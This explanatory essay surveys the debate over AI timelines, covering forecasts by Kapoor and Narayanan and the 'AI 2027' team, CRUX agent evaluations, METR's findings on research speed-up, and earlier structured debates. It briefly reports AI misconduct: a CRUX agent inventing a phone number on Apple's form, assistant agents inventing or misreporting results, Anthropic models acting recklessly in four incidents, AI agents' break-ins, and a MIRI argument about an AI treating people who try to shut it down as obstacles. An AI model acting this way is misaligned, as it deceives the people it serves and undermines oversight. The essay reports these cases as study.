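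This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint that benchmarks are poor measures of real work, since two models with equal scores differed so much in practice. It gives less support to their forecast that people will outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. An average of 82% on an expert's own work leaves a gap, but it isn't clear that the gap will take decades to close.

The forecast about simple errands runs to the end of 2029, so nobody can yet say whether AI will be able to book a flight to Paris reliably by then. Booking on an ordinary website depends on using a computer by sight. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents in early 2026 were still much worse at this than at working with text, and that the visual tasks they could manage were between a tenth and a hundredth as long as the text tasks.

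Their forecast about new science was bolder. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how quickly 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, becomes harder as it gets larger. Computer scientists had used it to show that many other problems were hard. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

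Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song later published a fast new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes them as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their part was to check, simplify and clarify the work. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that in early December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in the study of shapes.

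The five authors could reply that people usually chose these problems, whereas a fully independent scientist would also decide what was worth studying. But many human scientists work on questions that someone else chose, and we still credit them with their discoveries.

The better reply is that mathematics is unusual. A computer can check a proof, so an AI can find out quickly and cheaply whether its work is right, whereas a biologist may have to wait months for an experiment. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the need to learn from the real world to slow AI down, and a proof about prime numbers doesn't test that expectation. The forecast may still hold for experimental science, but as written it also covers mathematics and computer science, where it failed more than two years before its end date.

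The forecast's failure is evidence that AI's abilities have grown faster than either side publicly predicted. It does not automatically favour one side, since all five authors made the forecast. They also predicted in the same forecast that the world would look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs. That part has held up so far. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026).

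The sevenfold increase that METR calculated in the rate at which loss falls seems to conflict with another shared expectation, that AI research would speed up before strong AGI but not dramatically. Only a broader measure could show that AI research as a whole had accelerated that much, because loss measures one part of AI progress and these figures come from one company's models predicting that company's own code. AI also may not have caused the faster progress.

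The five authors were right that AI would continue to be misaligned. Anthropic concluded that its models had behaved in a misaligned way in the four incidents, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The incidents support both sides' advice not to rely on alignment alone, but they don't show that such failures will become catastrophic, which the two sides disagree about.

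### What CRUX tests

In April 2026, five months after the joint statement promised new metrics, Kapoor and Narayanan launched CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) with 15 other researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry. The researchers run what they call open-world evaluations, in which they give AI agents long, messy tasks in realistic settings and then read through what the agents did.

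Kapoor and colleagues think benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI can do. If a task is precise enough for a computer to grade, developers can train AI to do well on it without making AI more useful. An agent may also fail a task it could otherwise do because a website requires proof that the user is human. In an open-world evaluation, a person can help with such obstacles. This makes it easier to find out what AI can do at its best, which helps warn people about abilities that may soon be widespread.

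In CRUX's first experiment, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The experiment cost about $1,000, but only $25 was for building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had made a decision. Without being asked, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3.

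People had to intervene five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of its login details. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing.

The agent handled most of a bureaucratic process that benchmarks rarely cover, and the researchers warned Apple to expect automated spam. But the false phone number resembles the failures the joint statement predicted on everyday errands. Because this was a single run, it can show that the task is possible but not how often an agent would succeed.

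### Can AI agents do open-ended research?

CRUX's study of AI research, published in the summer of 2026, bears more directly on the main dispute. The "AI 2027" scenario depends on AI automating AI research, and most tests of that ability measure how well an agent can improve a known score. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to see how well agents would do when they had to decide what evidence would answer a question.

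Submitting AI-written papers to a conference would be an imperfect test, because acceptance is partly luck. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only those accepted.

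The researchers therefore devised a "shadow evaluation". They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers by other researchers and gave it to an agent that could not see the findings. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as if for a conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, additional computing power and full access to the web.

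The graders rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature and done all the engineering, which included repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled those the human researchers had started with, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon.

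The agent working on personas had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it argued that no method of the kind it was looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second agent's paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

Neither agent used even half of its $3,000. Both could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviewers found many of the problems that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims rather than starting again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could eventually help train better AI researchers, but say they cannot tell whether this one recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.

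The agents did not cheat, and they surprised the researchers by giving up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against those claims. Assistant agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, worked on the data question with OpenAI's own software. It used a more realistic dataset but also failed to make a new contribution. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and had almost nothing left for writing the paper.

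Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators who study AI professionally for predictions. Their median forecast was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, and most expected them to select results that looked good, but neither happened.

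Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. The core team disclosed that some of its members are known for thinking runaway superintelligence unlikely. The team chose the papers and decided what counted as a lack of creativity, and some co-authors interpreted the failures differently. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's ability to do advanced AI research.

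AI has advanced since then, and the autumn's mathematical results make it hard to argue that AI cannot have original ideas. But Epoch's test in November found some of the same weaknesses in newer models, which relied on first attempts, reused existing ideas and preferred their own output to better human work. Together, these findings suggest that AI improves fastest where it can check its answers, and still has trouble judging the quality of research. For now, that fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view. The "AI 2027" team could reply that AI might not need such judgement to speed up its own development, and Kirgis and colleagues accept they cannot rule this out.

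### Is CRUX the promised joint metric?

CRUX does not seem to be the metric that the joint statement promised. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues name all 17 founders in the newsletter post announcing the project, also called *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. None of the people behind "AI 2027" is a founder or one of the research study's 24 authors. Helen Toner of CSET, where the joint statement began, took part in both CRUX and the statement, but she was not one of the statement's five authors.

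CRUX's stated aim is to provide evidence about what AI can do now and early warning of what may soon be common, whereas the joint metric was supposed to distinguish between two particular futures. Kapoor and colleagues say that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank AI systems, because the results of a few runs vary too much.

CRUX could still become part of a joint test. Its founders expect different things from AI, and Kirgis and colleagues think such evaluations are most persuasive when people who disagree run them. An "AI 2027" author could help choose the next research questions, and both sides could say beforehand what they would conclude if an agent's paper was accepted.

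## Has either side changed its conclusions since?

The "AI 2027" team moved its forecast later during 2025 and then earlier again, and in November 2026 it predicted that AI able to replace human AI researchers would arrive in 2027. Kapoor and Narayanan still hold their thesis, but Narayanan now names one development that could overturn it, and he wants governments to regulate that development. The two sides disagree more about timing than they did when they signed the joint statement. Hardly anyone on either side who changed their mind credits an opponent for it.

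### The changing dates of "AI 2027"

The title *AI 2027* makes the original forecast look earlier than it was. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that 2027 was only their single most likely year, and that their medians were later. A person can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still give most of the probability to later years. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031.

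Their later forecasts are about several different milestones:

- An *automated coder* exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.
- *Top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. This is close to the joint statement's "strong AGI", which must also be faster and cheaper than people.

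These are the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland have published:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
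| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Larsen's median also moved back in 2025, from 2031 to 2033. The forecasts lengthened in the same months as the debates with Kapoor and Narayanan, the CSET workshop and the drafting of the joint statement, but Lifland and Kokotajlo gave other reasons. Lifland moved to 2033 in July after correcting errors in the team's forecasting model and seeing evidence that AI could slow programmers down. He moved to 2035 in November because of early results from a new model, which the team published in December. Kokotajlo said that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. The conversations may have influenced them in ways neither man recorded, though probably not much.

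The forecast dates then moved earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the main reason was that AI had improved at programming faster than the team expected. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of this length's doubling time from five and a half months to four. He had also expected that an automated coder would need to complete tasks of about three years 80% of the time, but he reduced the task length to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

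### How much depends on a few guesses

In an update on 16 August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a forecasting method that shows how sensitive these dates are. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If uplift is 1, AI makes no difference, so the team assumed that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Write *u* for uplift today, *U* for the uplift at which an automated coder exists, and *d* for the doubling time. Then the wait is:

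time = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's best guesses were that uplift is 2 today, that it will be 20 when there is an automated coder, and that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. That amount then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. But Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for uplift today was 1.04, and growth from there would take about 44 months, until spring 2030. Nobody can measure uplift very well, and surveys of a company's own staff may exaggerate it.

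Lifland wanted later dates than the model gave, to allow for unnoticed mistakes, and had been glad of the same caution in 2025. But three months later, the model's dates turned out to be too late.

### The November 2026 update

METR spent three months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and published its report on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's main result, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. It also saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

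Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this greatly surprised them. METR had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues took to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

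All the forecasters on the team now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their simple extrapolations gave dates for the AI researcher from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate.

The agreement between methods is weaker support than it looks, because several of them use data from Anthropic and some rely on its employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them. The result also depends heavily on which value in METR's range is right. If Anthropic's progress was only 1.3 times as fast as before, and AI caused the same share of the increase, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.2, which would have been much less surprising. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain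 errors, though they thought these were unlikely to change the broad conclusion.

Since August the team has also assumed that companies develop AI as fast as is technically possible, whereas in its older forecasts it was unclear about whether to allow for a government slowdown. The new dates are therefore forecasts of what will happen if nobody intervenes. The team calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because it thinks companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

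The new dates also conflict with the joint statement, in which the team agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo now thinks there is more than a 50% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. He has dropped one of the shared forecasts, and the other side played no part in persuading him.

### How the team graded its own scenario

The team has also used the scenario as a forecasting tool, by comparing the pace of real events with the pace it predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, after more data had come in, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%.

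Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so a plain average would mostly have measured how fast companies were building data centres. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged within categories first, which gave 65%. A plain average would have given 75%, so their choice of method didn't favour them.

AI's contribution to the speed of AI research, the measure that matters most to the scenario, scored lowest, having moved at only 17% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained that they had overestimated this contribution when they wrote the scenario. By their revised estimates, it was growing about as fast as they had expected, but from a lower starting point. In November, after METR's report, they calculated that it was five months ahead of the scenario.

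Such a large swing in nine months could mean that AI research accelerated in 2026, or that estimates of uplift are too unreliable to use for grading. METR's report favours the first explanation because it is much better evidence than the team's earlier guesses, but it covers one company and gives a wide range.

The team thought most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 had held up. The predictions for mid-2026 did less well. The scenario has China merging its AI projects into one national effort around then, and the team saw no sign of this. The scenario's largest quantitative error was in predicting how prominent AI would become among the public's concerns.

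The writer Ramez Naam is much less impressed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the scenario with figures OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs on real work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the scenario implies that AI can complete tasks 111 times as long as OpenAI reports and 114 times as long as Google reports. Naam also found that the gap with OpenAI's figures grew between June and October 2026.

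This is a serious objection to the team's use of METR's task lengths, which the team called the best single piece of evidence about automated coding as recently as spring. It also quantifies Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint about benchmarks. But it doesn't refute METR's report on Anthropic, because AI could speed up research considerably by doing many short tasks while people plan the long ones. The two findings conflict only if rapid progress requires AI that can work alone for months.

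### What Narayanan now says

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said that "AI as Normal Technology" was a correct and useful way to think about AI's effects "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI. He took the possibility seriously but was not very worried about it, and he thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

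The exception for self-improving AI has changed more in prominence than in content. Kapoor and Narayanan had first denied that self-improving AI would refute their view, then conceded in the joint statement that it would make them more likely to be wrong. By July, Narayanan had included the exception in the first of the talk's three main claims. He did not say that anyone had persuaded him to. The "AI 2027" team had been pressing the point for over a year, so they may have influenced him, but this is unproven.

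Narayanan gave a fuller answer in September, after Anthropic released a chart showing how much of its research was done by AI at different levels of independence. He objected to people who took it as evidence of an intelligence explosion. He listed steps that people tend to conflate, none of which guarantees the next: handing a task to AI, automating the task, automating the whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and finally an explosion.

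His main evidence was software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. Many companies had since reached that point, yet they still needed engineers, released software only moderately faster and had little evidence that it was better for users. He expected research to go the same way. People would still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify, so they would continue to limit how fast research moved overall.

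He also cited a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists produce more while science as a whole advances more slowly by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who all use similar models may end up with similar ideas.

Narayanan mentioned the CRUX study, in which AI agents failed at open-ended research, but set it aside, conceding that AI might overcome those weaknesses in the near future. He now argued that automating every task in most mental jobs would still not bring a sudden break with the past, so his case no longer depended on what AI cannot do.

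Lifland and colleagues appear to have used the same chart two months later. They extended its lines to predict a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027, while Narayanan thought that a line reaching 100% would change little. More such charts are unlikely to bring the two sides closer to agreement, because they disagree about what would happen after a line reaches 100%.

METR's report is a harder test of Narayanan's view, because METR claims to have found faster progress, one of the later steps in the series, and to have traced most of it to AI. He could answer that METR measured progress mainly by an index of benchmark scores, and he had already argued that people can recognise real progress only in retrospect. But if the finding holds up and is repeated at other companies, his software precedent will look like a much weaker guide to AI research. He made both his statements before that report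 and before the autumn's results in mathematics and computer science.

Narayanan has moved closer to the other side on policy. He thinks the human bottleneck is essential for staying in control and that a fully closed loop of self-improvement could break that control. He therefore considers such a loop a more important and practical target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence. The joint statement had asked governments only to watch for secret, rapid self-improvement. His position is still well short of the pause that the "AI 2027" team wants, because a company could continue training larger models as long as people kept enough control of the process. The September note doesn't mention the summer's break-ins by AI agents, and he bases his case for regulation on his own account of human control.

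Kapoor and Narayanan are expanding their essay into a book. In their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, they said they planned to finish it in late 2026 and publish it in 2027. The other side now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

### Has the gap between experts and skeptics narrowed?

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts about AI. For a report published in November 2025, it gave them three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and writes Pulitzer-worthy novels. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. The average expert's figures were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

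The institute asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario, looking back from 2030, so these figures are not quite probabilities. Suppose an expert sees a 51% chance of a transformation so obvious that every panellist would choose "rapid", and a 49% chance of almost no progress. The average share choosing "rapid" is 51%, but the most likely share is 100%, and it isn't clear which the expert should report. The institute first presented the answers as chances of each scenario and corrected this after critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected.

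People also understood the scenarios very differently. One critic thought even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, while a co-author of the survey reported that some people believed it had already happened. Part of the slow scenario is now out of date, since AI found several new solutions to famous mathematical problems in autumn 2026.

More importantly, the scenarios describe what AI can do and don't cover extinction. In 2022 and 2023, the two sides often agreed about AI's abilities but still differed enormously about the risk. So even if experts and superforecasters answer LEAP's scenario question identically, their answers cannot show whether that gap has narrowed.

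The same difficulty affects a debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in late November 2026. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Both thought this was not a huge difference and that either number called for a serious plan. Erdil's median for full automation was still 2040. Their other main disagreement was about how AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and whether the good behaviour of today's AIs is much evidence about that. The skeptics and the concerned group had been unable to resolve a very similar question in 2023.

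*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Christiano's newest estimates. He sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, and a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. The 50% is not comparable with the concerned group's 20%, because it assumes companies move at full speed and because a disaster need not be as extreme as the 2023 study's existential catastrophe.

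The concerned group said it would watch the opinions of five researchers, including Christiano. It would have been reassured if three of them halved their estimates of the risk, but Christiano is calling for a pause, so he is unlikely to have halved his.

### Argument or events?

Lifland and Kokotajlo have kept a record of their own forecasts and their reasons for changing them. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021 and fell to about 2050 in 2022, after he badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. He attributed a later move, from 2038 to 2035, at least partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 because an argument by Lifland and a colleague convinced him.

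Arguments and the people around them did change their minds, but those people were mostly allies. That fits what the 2023 participants expected of themselves, but members of a group who learn mainly from each other can all become more wrong together. Lifland once tried to correct for this by assuming that people drawn to AI safety were biased toward early dates.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel comes closest to having changed sides. Earlier in 2026 he would probably have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He attributed the change both to debating the question on and off his podcast and to considering what AI's progress in fields where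 a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, implied for AI research.

Thomas Larsen of the "AI 2027" team worked with Patel on significant parts of the essay. This was a much closer exchange than a video call every two weeks. It may be the best example in this debate of someone with early forecast dates helping to persuade someone with later ones. But Patel changed his mind over about three months in which AI also produced some of its most striking results, so, as in the 2023 study, the effects of argument and news are hard to separate. Patel's previous date also comes from his own recollection, and nobody had asked him beforehand what would change it.

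Patel changed his dates without giving up his main objection, which he had made for a year and a half, that AI's poor ability to learn on the job makes it less useful at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reply to critics later that month, he said it was still "totally wrong" to conclude that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. His new dates depend on AI research being more like mathematics than like most office jobs, so that AI could automate that research first and then use it to overcome its remaining weaknesses.

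## What have other attempts to bring the two sides together found?

People who disagree about advanced AI have also argued in chatrooms, shared documents and podcasts, and answered the same surveys. The five exercises in the table found some agreement, mostly about policy or about what particular evidence would mean. Nobody is known to have changed sides during any of them.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they shared | Did anyone move? |
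|---|---|---|---|
| Chatroom debates on alignment, 2021 | Eliezer Yudkowsky and other researchers | One clear test, due by 2025 | Not on the main questions |
| Written debate on economic growth, 2023 | An economist and an AI researcher | What explosive growth would require | One ended with a range that included his first estimate |
| Joint article on transparency, 2024 | Two people who disagreed about a California AI bill | Four policies | Not on the bill |
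| Survey on faster AI research, 2025 | 8 experts and 10 superforecasters | What one research milestone would mean | Not tested |
| Podcast debate, November 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil | The need for a serious plan | No change reported |

### Long arguments

From September to November 2021, Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued with Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Rohin Shah and others about how AI would develop and how hard it would be to align. The dispute was mostly among people worried about AI risk. The concerned group in the 2023 study named Ngo, Christiano and Shah among the five researchers whose opinions it would watch.

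MIRI published the logs almost unedited. Yudkowsky argued that an AI powerful enough to protect the world from all later AIs would have to search through possible plans and pick the ones that scored best, which he thought very dangerous by default. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, compared such an AI to a laser that must hit a small, distant target and needs ways to refocus in fog and get around mirrors. In his analogy, people who try to shut the AI down or change its plans are also fog and mirrors, so they would be asking the AI to overcome every obstacle except them.

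Ngo doubted that this picture predicted much about real systems. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), he pointed out that AI had mastered challenges such as chess with far less general ability than people expected it to need. He thought fairly narrow systems might become superhuman at many kinds of scientific research too.

Ngo came to think that Yudkowsky's basic intuitions were not too implausible but could not support such strong conclusions. A reader quotes this verdict in the closing discussion, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022). Ngo thought he and Yudkowsky had different attitudes to very abstract ideas, and that more debate would probably run into the same problem. He suggested that people try reasoning from within Yudkowsky's worldview until they could rederive his conclusions, and then look for clearer cruxes.

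In the same discussion, Christiano said that he considered many possible futures, each with some probability, while Yudkowsky relied on strong regularities he expected to hold in all of them. Soares replied that people who imagine many hopeful futures often don't check whether the parts fit together. He compared them to someone who claims to picture a number that is both odd and even, and asked for at least one hopeful future in full detail. The 2023 participants also disagreed about how to reason, but these debates show that such differences can divide even people who are all worried about AI.

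Two years later, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu had a similar experience with a narrower question in *The Great Inflection?* (2023). Besiroglu, an AI researcher, thought there was a 65% chance of "explosive" economic growth once AI could do most or all of the tasks people do. Clancy, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, put it at 10% to 20%. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's annual rate for at least a decade. Clancy explained in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* that they argued slowly in a shared document over a few months.

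Besiroglu started from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. If a country doubles its workers and machines, it also gets more researchers and so more ideas, and output more than doubles. Computer chips can be made faster than the population can grow, so AI that replaces workers could remove the main limit on economic growth.

Clancy answered with a model in which progress requires many different tasks, all of them necessary. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, freeing people to work on the others, but every task also becomes 1% harder, the two effects cancel out and growth stays steady, much as it did in the twentieth century. Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth would most likely require automation to accelerate or become complete, but they disagreed about whether that would happen. Besiroglu expected investors to keep buying computing power until little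 was left for people to do, while Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks", such as clinical trials, planning permission and the time crops take to grow.

Besiroglu concluded that any probability between 25% and 75% struck a reasonable balance. That is more cautious than 65% but includes it, so it is hard to call this a change of mind. Clancy kept his view. He distrusted pure reasoning as a way to predict a world very different from the past, and said the same distrust made him doubt that a machine with much more reasoning power would transform the world so quickly. If that explains his view, a better theoretical argument for explosive growth would hardly move him.

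He proposed that they meet again once GDP per person has tripled. That would take about 55 years at 2% growth a year and about six at 20%, so the date of the meeting would be good evidence about who was right.

### Predictions that someone can check

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one thing they could test. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded their forecasts of whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. No money was at stake. Instead, each would gain credibility in proportion to the probability he had given to what happened:

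- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky's credibility would double relative to Christiano's (16 ÷ 8 = 2).
- If none did, Christiano's would rise by about a tenth relative to Yudkowsky's (92 ÷ 84 ≈ 1.1).

Christiano thought it would be reasonable to adjust by much less, since neither of them had studied the question carefully.

Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, but that he would change his mind less if the AI still couldn't solve the hardest problems. He put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years below 4%. This is close to Kahneman's protocol, because Christiano said beforehand how he would interpret a mixed result as well as a clear one.

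Systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025 by solving five of the six problems, and Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won their bet. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. The medal was therefore less informative about AI's progress than the two men might have expected when they chose it as their test.

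Christiano is now much more alarmed about the near future. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. But AI had advanced enormously since the Olympiad, so we can't safely attribute his greater alarm to the bet or the debate.

The two also looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano didn't, so that Yudkowsky could take a comparable risk. They found no clean disagreement that events would settle in time. Christiano offered a bet on several years of very fast growth before 2045, but recognized that Yudkowsky could win early only if the end of the world was clearly too close for that growth to happen first, when settling a bet would make little sense. He also doubted that one result could refute a whole outlook, writing that worldviews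 don't "usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined".

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people who forecast AI progress and ten superforecasters whether AI research would speed up threefold. This would require as much progress in some two-year period before 2029 as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which includes both increases in computing power and algorithms that use it more efficiently.

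The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The researchers then asked both groups what their estimates would be if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap fell from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concludes that learning whether AI can do this would resolve most of the disagreement about faster progress. If AI beat people on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, it would make little difference, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

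METR's conclusion is too strong, because these figures cover only the case where AI passes the month-long test. Suppose both groups gave AI a 20% chance of passing. To be consistent, the experts would have to lower their forecast to about 19.9% if AI failed, and the superforecasters would have to lower theirs to 5.5%. The gap would then be 14.4 points, wider than before. The test could still be very useful, but it would bring the groups together only if AI passed.

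The two groups disagreed much more about what would follow. The researchers asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. The superforecasters were split on that, and thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent most of the upheaval.

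The exact medians mean little with so few participants, and only four of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science or research experience in machine learning. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic also makes the superforecasters' 8% look low, although it used a different measure and covered only one company. But the Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern in 2022 and 2023, when participants agreed more about AI's progress than about its consequences.

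Kokotajlo and Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed about an earlier step. In their debate of 27 November 2026, Patel asked them why they gave such different odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Erdil said it depended on whether better software alone could drive one, with AI improving itself through many rounds while the companies' stock of chips and data stayed the same. Erdil put the chance of this within three years at 10% to 20%.

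That is already quite different from Erdil's earlier position. A 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast introduced Erdil and Besiroglu as people who thought an intelligence explosion was implausible but were convinced that explosive economic growth was coming. The sides therefore depend on the question, and Besiroglu, who was the believer in the debate with Clancy, counts as a doubter in this one.

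Kokotajlo and Erdil also made predictions for 2027. Erdil expects robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. His forecast is the better test of their disagreement, because Erdil's predictions will probably come true even if AI does much more than Erdil expects. If AI does only what Erdil predicts, that will count against Kokotajlo.

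### When opponents look for agreement

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball disagreed about the bill and still did after the veto. But they had found in private conversation that they agreed about much else, and in October they published an article together. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) sets out their four proposals:

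- Companies should tell the public when they first observe a major new ability in a model, without revealing how they achieved it. A government institute could pass this on without naming the company.
- They should publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow.
- They should publish their reasons for believing that a model won't cause a catastrophe, leaving out trade secrets. No regulator would have to approve these.
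- The law should protect employees who report violations or extreme risks. Ball and Kokotajlo suggested starting from the wording in SB 1047.

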